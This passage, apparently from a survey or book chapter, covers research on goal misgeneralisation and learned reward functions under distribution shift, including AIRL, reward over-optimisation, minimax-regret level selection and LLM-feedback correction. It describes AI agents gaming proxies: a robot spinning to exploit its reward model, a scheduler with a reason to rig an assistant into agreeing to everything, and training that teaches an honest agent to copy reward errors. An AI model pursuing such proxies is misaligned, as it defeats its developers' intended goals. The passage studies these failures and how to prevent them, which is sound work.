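The theorems of Richens and Everitt cover a wide range of shifts, because mixtures of interventions can produce any distribution over the environment's variables, including combinations that never occurred in training. But the variables and their possible values stay the same. Richens and Everitt exclude shifts that add or remove variables, change the utility or the decision, or filter which cases reach the agent.

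Something that stayed constant throughout training can still count as a variable. For example, people could always catch infections from one another, even when the risk was too low to influence where Alice met her friends. Richens and Everitt point out that a sufficiently complete set of variables always exists, so their first theorem can cover a pandemic, but only by assuming that the agent already responds correctly to changes in the risk of infection and in everything else that affects the utility. Nobody can check this assumption by training the agent in a world without pandemics. Adding variables makes the theorem imply more about what the agent knows, but also makes it harder to find an agent that meets the theorem's conditions.

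The results about agents that act over time have further limits. Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has a fixed, finite set of states, that its probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The last assumption fails if an agent clears a forest that can never regrow. Irreversible mistakes like this are among the main reasons to worry about large shifts.

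Some variables don't exist until after training. Suppose that the scheduler has an accurate causal model of everything that influenced Alice's replies during training. Alice then starts using an AI assistant that answers messages on her behalf. Here are two utilities that the scheduler might have learned:

U₁ = 1 if the reply to a booking is "yes", and 0 otherwise.

U₂ = 1 if the reply is "yes" and Alice wrote it, and 0 otherwise.

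While Alice wrote every reply, the two formulas gave the same utility. Changing her preferences, her friends, the restaurants or the risk of infection would not have made them differ, so a scheduler with zero regret under all those interventions could have learned either one. The designers may not have chosen between them, because they had no reason to think about assistants. They might want the scheduler to accept the assistant's replies for routine bookings but not for expensive ones, and neither formula makes that distinction.

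U₁ and U₂ can diverge further when new actions become available. If the scheduler later gains access to the assistant's settings, it has a reason under U₁ to make the assistant agree to everything, but not under U₂.

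## Do learned reward functions stay correct in new settings?

The scheduler that books Alice's social life could have learned either of two utilities, because both gave the same score to everything that happened in training. Developers face the same ambiguity when they learn an objective explicitly. In reward learning, they infer a reward function from what people do or prefer, then train an agent to maximise it. Inverse reinforcement learning uses an expert's demonstrations, and preference-based reward learning uses people's choices between pairs of behaviours. Unlike a policy, a reward function can train a new agent in a new setting, but only if it still ranks outcomes correctly there.

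### Two doors

Suppose an expert faces two doors. The left door leads to a room with a prize and the right one to an empty room. The true reward is 1 for being in the prize room and 0 everywhere else, so the expert always goes left. From the expert's choices, an algorithm might infer a reward of 0 for the action "go left" and −1 for "go right". An agent that maximises this learned reward also goes left and reaches the prize. If someone then swaps the rooms, "go left" still has the higher learned reward, so the agent walks into the empty room.

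The learned reward is closely related to the true one. In 1999, Ng and colleagues described a way to change a reward without changing the best behaviour, called potential-based shaping. A designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and replaces the reward r for moving from s to s′ with

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. Take γ = 1, and give the starting point and the prize room a potential of 1, and the empty room and the end of the episode a potential of 0. Going left now earns 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and going right earns 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. Being in the prize room earns 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The total for each path is exactly 1 lower than under the true reward, so the paths keep their order.

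If we recalculated the formula after the swap, going left would earn −1, and the agent would choose correctly. But the learned reward stores a number for each action, calculated from the old layout. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call such a reward entangled with the environment's dynamics, the rules for what each action leads to.

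### Separating the reward from the layout

Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains two components against each other. A policy learns to imitate the expert, while a classifier called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's steps from the policy's. The discriminator gives each step the score

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

and estimates the probability that the step came from the expert as e^f / (e^f + π(a | s)), where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy would take that action. The terms with h have the same form as shaping, so they can absorb it. Since g depends only on the current state, it has no way to reward "go left" as such. After training, developers keep g as the reward and discard h.

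Fu and colleagues prove that if the true reward and the learned reward both depend only on the state, a learned reward that produces the right behaviour in training will also produce the right behaviour under any other dynamics. The proof assumes that a chain of states connects any two states, and that an agent can reach both states in each neighbouring pair of the chain in one step from some common state.

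"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (AIRL) first reports tests in random environments with 16 states. When the effects of the actions were changed, a learned reward that depended only on the state still led to optimal behaviour, while one that also depended on actions did little better than moving at random. In a small maze, a wall was moved to block the route used in the demonstrations, and only the state-only version of AIRL consistently reached the target. Another test learned a reward on a simulated four-legged robot, whose two front legs were then shrunk and disabled. A new policy trained on the learned reward turned the robot round and crawled forward on its hind legs, scoring 130.3. A policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5, and one copied from the undamaged robot scored −58.8.

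These shifts changed how the agent could reach its goal, but not the goal itself or the description of each state. Restricting AIRL to state-only rewards also reduced its score from 1,839.8 to 891.9 in a running task with no shift, possibly because the true reward there depends partly on actions. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise states the guarantee only for true rewards that depend on the state alone.

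### What unlimited data would leave open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows which rewards remain possible after an algorithm has seen unlimited data of a given kind. This ambiguity is harmless if all the remaining rewards lead to the same behaviour in the setting where they will be used.

Demonstrations of optimal behaviour leave a lot open, because they show which actions are best but not by how much. Comparisons can reveal more. Researchers usually assume that people choose between behaviours A and B according to the Bradley–Terry model:

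P(B preferred to A) = e^G(B) / (e^G(A) + e^G(B)),

where G is a behaviour's return. If B's return is higher by 1, people choose it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, they choose it 88% of the time. The frequency of mistakes therefore shows how much better B is. People who never made mistakes would reveal only the order.

According to Skalse and colleagues, unlimited noisy comparisons of short pieces of behaviour determine the reward for every transition that is possible in the training environment, but place no constraint on the reward for impossible transitions. In the two-door example, going left into the empty room was impossible during training, so the reward for that transition could be anything. The swap makes the transition possible.

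Some data depend only on average rewards, so even more reward functions fit them. Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to a room worth 1 or a room worth 0. Rewards of 100 and −99 also average 0.5, so they fit the expert's behaviour just as well. If the action always leads to the second room after a shift, its true reward is 0, but its learned reward could be −99. Skalse and colleagues prove that for a wide range of data sources, including demonstrations, an action's learned reward could be any number wherever the probabilities of its outcomes have changed.

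The theorem applies even to tiny shifts, but only with extreme learned rewards. If the odds move from 50:50 to 51:49, the learned rewards for the two rooms must be about 475 and −475 for the action to average 10. Capping the size of rewards would therefore limit the damage from small shifts but not from large ones.

Data from several environments would help. For example, if an expert went left before the swap and right after it, we could rule out a reward for going left. As with training a classifier across environments, this works only if the environments differ in the relevant feature.

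### Accurate on average, wrong at the top

Developers have limited data and usually check a reward model by measuring its accuracy on comparisons that weren't in its training data. This doesn't test the reward model against a policy that is searching for high scores.

A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a language model produces good answers, worth 1, and bad answers, worth 0, about equally often. The reward model scores them all correctly except for one answer in 1,000, which is bad but gets a score of 2. Given one good and one bad answer, the reward model picks the good one 99.8% of the time. A developer generates several answers to each question and uses the highest-scoring one.

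| Answers generated | Average score from the reward model | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 0.37 |

As the score keeps rising, the true value rises at first and then falls, which researchers call reward over-optimisation. The questions and the standard for a good answer stay the same, so the distribution shift comes from the selection, which makes a rare kind of answer common.

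If optimisation makes no situation more than k times as common as it was in the data, the average error grows by at most a factor of k, so a low error is enough when k is small. In the example, choosing the best of 1,000 answers makes the misleading kind about 630 times as common, and the average error rises from 0.002 to 1.26. A developer who knows the error was 0.002 can't tell whether the policy's regret will be small without knowing how far optimisation will move the policy from the data.

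Language-model developers encountered this problem early. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) describes a finding by Bai and colleagues that a reward model predicted human preferences less well on answers it scored highly. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) cites Gao, Schulman and Hilton, among others, for cases where optimising a learned reward harms performance because the reward depends on features that accompany good behaviour without causing it.

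### Robots that maximised the wrong reward

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied this in three simulated robot tasks with known true rewards. The researchers produced behaviour of varying quality by adding noise to an expert policy, used the true reward to label the better behaviour in each of 52,326 pairs, and trained a reward model on the labels. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

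| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In every task, the reward model scored the policy trained on it higher than the successful policy (45.0 versus 3.4 in the reaching task, for example), so poor policy training can't explain the failures. Human error can't explain them either, because the labels came from the true reward.

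In most of the feeding robot's training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. Let y be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, with negative values behind it. The true reward favours a small |y|, but the reward model had learned to favour a small y. The two rewards agree until the spoon passes the mouth. After that, the learned reward keeps increasing as the spoon moves further behind the person's head.

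In the reaching task, the reward model correctly ranked folding the arm below touching the target. But it gave a very high score to folding the arm and then spinning fast, which is what the policy did. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the speed of the joints, greatly improved performance. Tien and colleagues found that a reward model's test accuracy was not strongly related to how well the resulting policy behaved, and in some cases a more accurate model led to a worse policy, so developers could not have relied on test accuracy to find this problem.

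*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term "reward confusion" for reward models that depend on spurious correlations. Here the reward model learned the proxy and the policy pursued it successfully, whereas in the coin and maze games the reward was correct and the policy learned a proxy for it. A system could have both problems.

### Training a second agent

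A learned reward can fail even if the environment stays the same. In preference-based learning, a policy and a reward model usually develop together. The policy produces behaviour, someone compares examples of it, and the comparisons update the reward model. McKinney and colleagues froze the finished reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

One experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The researchers trained the original policy for between one and eight million steps, using the same number of comparisons each time. For each training length, they learned ten reward models and trained five new agents on each model. Training the original policy for longer improved it but made the new agents worse.

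A likely reason is that a well-trained policy soon produces mostly good behaviour, so the reward model is trained on few examples of how bad behaviour turns into good. A new agent has to start at that stage, which the original policy has already passed. In a simpler environment, McKinney and colleagues did not find a significant increase in failures with more training, so the effect may depend on the task.

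The simpler environment had two rooms joined by a doorway, with a reward for staying in the inner one. The original policies rarely visited the outer room, and the reward model sometimes gave very high scores to places there. Some new agents did much better than the original policy, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When the researchers averaged five reward models trained on different samples of the data, every new agent did at least as well as the original policy.

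Averaging helps because separate networks tend to make different mistakes where there is no data. If five networks make independent errors of the same typical size, the typical error of their average is less than half as large. But all five could learn the same shortcut. If the data never include a spoon behind someone's head, all five might give higher reward to a small y, and their average would too.

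If a reward model can't train a new agent in the environment where it was learned, developers have little reason to trust it in another. McKinney and colleagues therefore recommend using the reward model to train a new agent as a standard test. This is more demanding than measuring test accuracy, but it requires an independent way to judge the new agent's behaviour.

### Reward models for language models

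Language-model developers often train reward models on pairs of answers that a stronger model has compared. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RM-Distiller*, warn that the two answers often differ in length, formatting and style, so a reward model can learn those differences instead of quality. They trained reward models from a three-billion-parameter language model and tested them on RM-Bench, a benchmark of answer pairs at three levels of difficulty. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

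| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, with GPT-4o choosing the better answers | 91.9 | 62.3 | 13.6 |
| RM-Distiller, with GPT-4o as teacher | 86.4 | 64.8 | 32.2 |
| Ordinary training on existing preference labels | 81.7 | 64.5 | 43.2 |
| RM-Distiller on existing preference labels, with GPT-4o as teacher | 87.0 | 68.9 | 42.0 |
| GPT-4o judging the answers itself | 83.8 | 70.9 | 48.2 |

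Guessing would score 50%, so a model that scores 13.6% must be using some feature, possibly style or length, that usually points to the wrong answer in the hard pairs.

RM-Distiller tries to remove such cues by having the teacher correct a bad answer with as few changes as possible. For example, if an answer says that `L[0]` gives the last item of a Python list, the teacher changes only `L[0]` to `L[-1]`. The two answers then have almost the same length and style, so the reward model has to learn from the correction. This resembles an intervention on a single variable. The method also teaches the reward model how much better one answer is than the other and preserves the model's general language ability, so the edited pairs may not account for all of the improvement.

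The improvement on hard pairs also depended on where the labels came from. RM-Distiller raised accuracy from 13.6% to 32.2% when GPT-4o supplied the labels, but made no real difference when the dataset already had preference labels. No model in the comparison scored above 54.8% on the hard pairs. Most of the models were small and the rest were older, so stronger reward models may do better.

### Giving reasons for a preference

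A choice between two behaviours doesn't show what the person liked about the better one. Hwang and colleagues ask for a reason as well. In their main experiment, a robot has to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube always has the same colour within each task, and the test swaps the colours. Their method, ReCouPLe, works in three steps:

1. A language model turns a reason such as "the cube is larger" into a list of numbers, or vector, ψ. A trainable network turns the robot's behaviour into another vector, φ.
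2. The method splits φ into a part that points in the direction of ψ and a remainder. If φ is (3, 4) and ψ is (1, 0), the parts are (3, 0) and (0, 4).
3. Training makes the first part account for the preference. In the stricter version, it also pushes the remainder to contribute the same reward to both behaviours.

The table shows how often image-based reward models preferred the right behaviour when the task was to pick up the larger cube. The rows with reasons are for the stricter version.

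| Training | Familiar colours | Swapped colours |
|---|---|---|
| One task, no reasons | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Two tasks, no reasons | 87.0% | 16.7% |
| Two tasks, with reasons | 98.0% | 70.7% |
| Four tasks, no reasons | 86.7% | 53.3% |
| Four tasks, with reasons | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The two figures in the first row add up to 100%, as they would if swapping the colours reversed every judgement. Adding a second task without reasons didn't help, even though the larger cube had the opposite colour in that task. The reward model also receives a description of the task, so it could learn to reward red in one task and blue in the other.

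The gains were smaller when the reward model worked from exact measurements instead of images. In one of the four tasks, accuracy with swapped colours was lower with reasons (86.0%) than without them (90.7%). Reasons still helped when only a quarter of the pairs had them. Accuracy on the picking task was then 78.3%, compared with 82.0% when every pair had a reason and 54.0% for ordinary single-task training. Accuracy also held up when the researchers reworded the reasons in 16 ways.

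Swapping the colours is a large shift because it reverses a correlation, but it adds nothing new to the scene. Hwang and colleagues also tested an unfamiliar task, in which a robot had to pick up and place an object without the wall that was present in training. On this task, the stricter version scored 66.3%, compared with 54.7% without reasons and 50% for guessing. Their simulated labellers always gave a true reason, but people may not know why they prefer something, or may leave out a condition that has never mattered before.

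### Inferring what a person meant

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) addresses new objects more directly. Suppose someone shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class, and the robot later encounters molding clay. A reward learned from the paintbrush could give the clay any score. GIFT uses a language model to infer the person's intent by comparing the demonstrations with behaviour the person didn't prefer. If the inferred intent is "pack art supplies", GIFT queries the language model again to match the clay to the paintbrush. The robot then applies its old reward as if the clay were a paintbrush, and treats irrelevant objects as distractions.

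The researchers tested this on four simulated tabletop tasks with more than 50 unseen objects. They measured how often the reward identified which of two behaviours a person would prefer. GIFT beat the next-best method by 20% on the two more complex tasks and by 7% on the other two. Matching objects by appearance or by the similarity of their names led to mistakes such as treating a toothbrush like a paintbrush.

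These objects were new to the reward function but familiar to the language model, so the test depends on how well the language model infers ordinary human purposes. This gives some support to Millidge's view that knowledge of what people value can extend to situations where a system has had no practice. It also moves the risk to the language model. If the model infers "pack painting supplies", the robot will leave the clay behind, and Amin and colleagues note that GIFT cannot abstain when it is uncertain. They prove a limit on the error from matching objects, but the proof assumes that objects the language model treats as equivalent deserve similar rewards.

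Another approach has a model predict what success looks like. In *RoboScape-R* (Tang, Shang and colleagues, 2025), one model generates an image of the completed task, and the robot earns reward as its surroundings come to resemble that image. The robot also earns reward when a model predicts that the task is done. Policies trained this way performed 37.5% better on average than the alternatives in settings outside their training domain. That figure measures the policies' success, so we can't infer from it whether the reward would also favour a scene that merely looks finished.

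The tests of GIFT and ReCouPLe involve much less optimisation than the robot experiments of Tien and colleagues. GIFT scored prepared pairs of behaviours and, on a physical robot, ranked sets of four. ReCouPLe trained policies on its learned rewards, but from recorded behaviour, which limits how far a policy can move into unfamiliar states. Tien and colleagues' reaching robot, which learned to spin, had a million rounds of training to find an error in its reward model.

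## Can training or asking for help prevent the wrong goal from being learned?

An agent trained with a correct reward can still learn a proxy if pursuing the proxy rarely lowers its reward during training. For example, a mouse that always runs to the corner of its maze loses almost no reward when the cheese is nearly always there. Developers could give more weight to the rare mazes with the cheese elsewhere, if they can train on them. Otherwise, they will need another source of information about what they want, such as unlabelled data, an expert or a language model.

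### How training can overlook a wrong goal

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* defines the problem precisely for agents trained on many levels of a game. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return under the true goal. In a proxy-distinguishing shift, the share of C-distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β in deployment, and all other levels are non-distinguishing.

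Ordinary training is meant to maximise average return but usually falls slightly short. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training may produce any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. The first theorem is that if α ≤ ε, one of these policies is optimal for the proxy in deployment, but its return under the true goal is more than βC below the best possible.

For example, suppose 1% of training levels distinguish the true goal from the proxy, and training can stop once average return is within 0.02 of the best possible. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing in 99% of levels and at most 1 in each of the rest. Its average loss is therefore at most 0.01, so training may stop with this policy. If it loses more than 0.8 in every deployment level, its average loss there is also more than 0.8.

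This theorem extends Friedl and colleagues' lemma to training that tolerates small losses. Like the lemma, it shows that a bad outcome is possible, not that it is likely.

### Minimising the worst regret

Minimax-regret training looks for the policy π with the smallest worst-case regret, or shortfall against the best possible policy:

minimise, over π, the largest regret of π on any distribution of levels.

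The second theorem is that a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret loses at most ε in deployment. The proof assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about its level. A single policy could then be optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of zero has a regret of at most ε on every distribution of levels, including the one in deployment. In the example, the loss would be at most 0.02 instead of more than 0.8.

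The same ε is a much stricter requirement here because it limits worst-case regret instead of average loss. A policy that fails completely in 1% of levels has an average loss of only 0.01, but its worst-case regret is 1. The second theorem's guarantee is stronger because it assumes that training meets this stricter requirement.

The guarantee also weakens when the agent can't see everything. Suppose some levels hide a prize behind one of two identical doors. Whatever the agent does, it will choose wrongly at least half the time in one of the two arrangements, so its worst-case regret can't fall below 0.5. It then has no incentive to reduce a regret of 0.5 in other levels, even if it could easily do better there. The researchers say a refined version of the objective can address this.

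An adversary that looks for low returns will choose mazes where walls block off the cheese, because every policy earns zero there. When the researchers trained agents to maximise their worst return, about 80% of the adversary's stored levels were unsolvable in most runs, compared with about 18% in ordinary sampling, and the agents did badly even in familiar levels. Minimising regret avoids this problem because an agent has no regret in a maze that nobody could solve.

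### Choosing levels by regret

No algorithm can check every distribution of levels, so practical methods approximate the adversary. The simpler of the two methods in these experiments, prioritised level replay (PLR), repeats three steps:

1. Generate new levels in the ordinary way, let the current agent play them, and estimate its regret in each.
2. Keep the levels with the highest estimates in a store of 4,096.
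3. Train the agent on levels from the store and update their estimates.

The second method, ACCEL, also makes edited copies of the levels it trains on and stores those with high regret. In the main experiments, an edit could, for example, move a wall or the mouse's starting point, but it could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. ACCEL therefore had to find one of the rare distinguishing levels before it could make more by editing.

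Neither method needs anyone to identify the proxy or label the levels that expose it, whereas group DRO needs labelled groups. But the two methods do need an estimate of the best possible return in each level. The practical estimate is the highest return the agent has achieved in that level so far. The researchers compared this with the exact value, which they calculated using an algorithm that solves each maze. Developers would not have such an algorithm for most real tasks.

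### Results in three grid worlds

The researchers built three kinds of maze, two of them similar to mazes used by Langosco and colleagues. In the first, the proxy is the corner where the cheese usually lies. In the second, it is the dish the cheese usually sits on. The third has three keys and ten chests in most training levels, and ten keys and three chests in the test. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in the original training distribution from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried distributions with no distinguishing levels and with only distinguishing levels.

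In the corner and key mazes, ordinary training kept producing agents that pursued the proxy until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the dish mazes, the figure was about 1%. The agents that pursued the proxy still did well in familiar levels and scored highly on the proxy in the test, so they had not simply lost their skill. The 2% of varied levels that was enough in CoinRun therefore can't be relied on in other games.

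Regret-based selection lowered the share of distinguishing levels needed for training to work. In the corner mazes, every version worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three environments at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 in 100,000. However, maps of performance by cheese position showed that some of the trained agents still did poorly when the cheese was in certain positions.

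Selecting levels roughly doubled the computing time, because the agent has to play extra levels to estimate its regret. In the dish mazes, longer ordinary training gradually corrected the agent when 1 in 1,000 levels was distinguishing. With fewer such levels, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training left the agent less robust than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

The dish result also depended on how the researchers encoded the maze. The agent's input was a stack of grids, with the dish encoded in six and the cheese in only one. When the dish also had just one grid, even ordinary training was fairly robust with very few distinguishing levels. This fits the earlier two-feature model, in which the more prominent feature gets more weight.

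A further experiment tested whether training on some cheese positions helped with others. In the distinguishing levels used for training, the cheese appeared only in a region around the corner, while in the test it could appear anywhere. Regret-based methods generalised well in some cases, but ordinary training did badly for every size of region. Most of these comparisons used a single training run, so they are only suggestive.

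### Why regret-based selection sometimes failed

In the key mazes, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it used the practical estimate of regret. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so an agent rarely gets a high return there by luck. Suppose the best possible return in a level is 2.8, but the agent has never scored more than 1.2 and now averages 1.1. Its true regret is 1.7, but the estimate is only 0.1. ACCEL would then rank the level as almost mastered and train the agent on other levels instead.

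PLR can't select levels that never appear, so it failed when no training level was distinguishing. The main version of ACCEL failed too. An ACCEL variant whose edits could put the cheese anywhere, or change whether keys or chests were scarce, still succeeded. But this works only if someone includes the right variable among the possible edits. The second theorem has the same limit, because it covers only shifts within the set of levels the adversary can choose from.

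The most important assumption is that the reward is correct in the rare levels. The researchers acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong there, and selection by regret could then make matters worse. For example, an agent might honestly label code as correct or incorrect, while the engineer who sets its rewards overlooks a subtle bug in one program in 1,000. Honesty lowers the agent's average reward by only 0.001, so ordinary training might leave it honest. But the honest agent has a regret of 1 on the programs the engineer got wrong, so regret-based selection would find those programs and train on them until the agent learned to copy the mistakes.

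The researchers hope that more capable systems will also be better at finding or creating high-regret levels. By the same reasoning, these systems should be better at finding errors in the reward. But selection makes those errors easier to catch, since developers could check the reward in the few thousand stored levels instead of in millions.

### Learning several rules and choosing between them

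Sometimes developers can't train in the new setting with a reliable reward, but they do have unlabelled examples from it. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use such examples to find several rules that fit the training data and then ask which one people meant. Their method, DivDis, trains one network with two or more output layers, called heads. For a classifier whose training photographs show cows only on grass and camels only on sand, it works as follows:

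1. Train every head to label the training photographs correctly.
2. At the same time, make the heads' answers on the unlabelled photographs as close to statistically independent as possible. One head may then classify by animal and another by background.
3. Find the unlabelled photographs on which the heads disagree most, ask a person to label a few, and keep the head that gets most of them right.

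Step 2 rewards independence rather than disagreement because a head rewarded for disagreeing could learn to always give the opposite answer to another head while relying on the same feature. An optional extra term stops a head from giving every new photograph the same label.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on the bird photographs described earlier, using only training images in which the background matched the bird. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 82.4%. Choosing between two independently trained networks gave 36.0%, probably because both had learned the background. DivDis with four labels from the new setting also beat retraining the last layer with 128 labels. On the stacked images of digits and vehicles, DivDis scored over 75% when the digit always matched the label, while other methods did no better than guessing.

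DivDis was less successful at recognising blond hair in photographs of faces. When developers could use group labels to choose settings, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for a method called Just Train Twice. Without those labels, DivDis stayed at 55.0% and Just Train Twice fell to 40.6%. DivDis may have done poorly because hair colour and gender are correlated in the new photographs too, so heads that used the right features would not give independent answers.

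The method also needs unlabelled examples in which the intended feature and the proxy give different answers. If every cow in the new photographs also stands on grass, a head that detects the animal and a head that detects the background will give the same answers, and training on those photographs will not push the model to learn both. If no head has learned the intended rule, a few labels will only identify the best of the wrong heads.

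### Two rewards for CoinRun

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to an agent in *CoinRun*. Their algorithm, ACE, belongs to Aligned AI, a company where some of them worked, and its details are proprietary. After ordinary training, the agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any reward, and recorded images from the first 50 steps in each. ACE compared these images with the training data and produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end.

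A person then looked at a high-scoring image for each function and chose the right function. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the new kind of level, using the chosen function as its reward. Armstrong and colleagues also tried an agent that maximised the average of the two functions, without a human choice. They tested all the agents on 50,000 levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it reached the coin |
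|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| ACE, averaging both rewards | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a human choice | 71.7% |

Armstrong and colleagues call the final result a fourfold improvement over ordinary training because the ACE agent beat random moves to the right by 16.2 points, while the ordinary agent beat them by 3.6. Better survival skills can't explain why, in one level, the ACE agent turned back for a coin behind it while the ordinary agent kept jumping against the end wall.

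The agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, so the claim to have solved CoinRun is too strong. It also practised in the new kind of level before the test, which means its goal did not simply carry over from training. The person's choice is information about the reward, although Armstrong and colleagues say that the agent used no new reward information. Because the algorithm is proprietary, other researchers can't easily check whether it would find the right two hypotheses in a less familiar game.

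### Asking an expert

An agent could instead stop and ask for help when something looks unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They trained one agent with the coin always at the end and a second, the expert, with the coin in random places. When the first agent asked for help, the expert chose its action for one time step. They then ran different rules for when to ask on 1,000 test levels and compared them at the same overall rate of asking.

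Five of the rules used the agent's uncertainty about its next action to decide when it should ask for help. For instance, it might ask whenever the probability of its most likely action fell below the 20th percentile of the values from training. All five did better than never asking. But the agent mostly asked at the wall at the end, after it had passed the coin, and rarely at the coin.

A basic difficulty with using uncertainty to detect a wrong goal is that an agent that has learned to seek the end of the level can be quite sure how to get there, wherever the coin is. It is more likely to become uncertain once it has reached the end and the level continues.

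Trinh and colleagues therefore tried an anomaly detector. It learns the smallest sphere that encloses the training observations, and the agent asks for help when a new observation lies too far from the sphere's centre. This worked better, especially with the agent's internal features as input instead of the raw image. But asking at random times worked about as well, and clearly better than the rules based on uncertainty. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests spread the expert's guidance through the level, so some of it comes before the agent has missed the coin.

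To find out how much better a rule could be, the researchers trained two systems directly on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. Both did far better than every other rule. The system that received the raw image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The one that received the first agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't. This second system had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be.

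Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal features don't represent the coin at all. The evidence is indirect, because they tested only the layer just before the output, and a system might ignore a weak signal for the coin if ledges were easier to use. The result still suggests that a network trained with the coin always in one place may discard the information it would need to detect a change. The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied did track the cheese, but it had trained with the cheese in varying positions.

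Asking for help also left the agent's goal unchanged. The expert took individual actions in the agent's place, but the agent learned nothing from them, so it would run past the next coin without the expert. Trinh and colleagues suggest that future agents should learn from the help they get.

Later work has focused on when an agent should ask for help. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark with simulated experts in several domains, where an agent has no contact with experts in training and must decide during the test when to hand over control. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) used records of how useful past interventions had been to train a robot's rule for asking. The rule improved exploration and reduced unnecessary alerts, but the failures involved navigation. A stuck robot can often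 detect that it has stopped making progress, but a robot that is efficiently pursuing the wrong goal may not detect any problem.

### Stating the goal in words

Developers could also tell the agent what they want, an approach Giulio Starace explored in a 2023 master's thesis, *Addressing goal misgeneralization with natural language interfaces*. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Starace investigated agents that receive a description of their task in ordinary language, aiming to shift their inductive bias towards the intended goal.

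Whether an instruction helps depends on what its words mean to the agent. If the agent only receives "get the coin" in levels with the coin at the end, it can earn full reward by running right whenever it receives those words. The instruction would help more if the agent had learned the word "coin" elsewhere, such as from a pretrained language model, or if it had also trained on "go to the end" in levels where that required different behaviour. In the cube experiment by Hwang and colleagues, task descriptions alone did not stop the reward model from following colour instead of size.

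### Feedback from a language model

A language model can also act as a supervisor. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used GPT-4 Turbo to correct a maze agent:

1. They trained the agent for 50 million steps with the cheese somewhere in a region around the upper right corner.
2. They showed GPT-4 examples of its behaviour and asked how the goal might fail to generalise. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the agent could be confusing the cheese with its location.
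3. They ran the agent in mazes with the cheese anywhere and had GPT-4 compare 1,800 pairs of the resulting paths. GPT-4 tended to favour whichever path came second, so they asked about each pair in both orders.
4. They trained a reward model on these preferences and used it as the agent's reward for another 25 million steps in the original mazes.

The researchers repeated this with regions of ten different sizes. In the test, the agent did better than one with ordinary training for seven of the sizes and about the same for the other three. It earned the maximum reward in training every time, so the correction did not damage its skill. The gain was largest with a region of size four. With larger regions, ordinary training already did more to teach the agent to look for the cheese.

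GPT-4 could supervise the task much better than it could perform it. When judging whether a path reached the cheese, it was correct 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but it solved only 10% of the mazes itself. This supports Millidge's claim that recognising success is usually easier than achieving it. However, the prompts specified that the goal was the cheese and marked its position in a text version of each maze, so the experiment didn't test whether a language model can work out an intended goal that isn't stated.

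The reward model also learned from mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, as in the test. Nait El Barj and Sautory never trained the agent in those mazes, because they wanted a method for cases where developers can't change the training environment or don't have its reward function. But the method still requires running the agent in the new setting and recording what it does.

The method didn't help with a region of size one, where the cheese was always in the corner. The reward model could penalise an agent for going to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere, but the cheese was never elsewhere in the training mazes.

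## Do aims and values trained into language models hold in unfamiliar settings?

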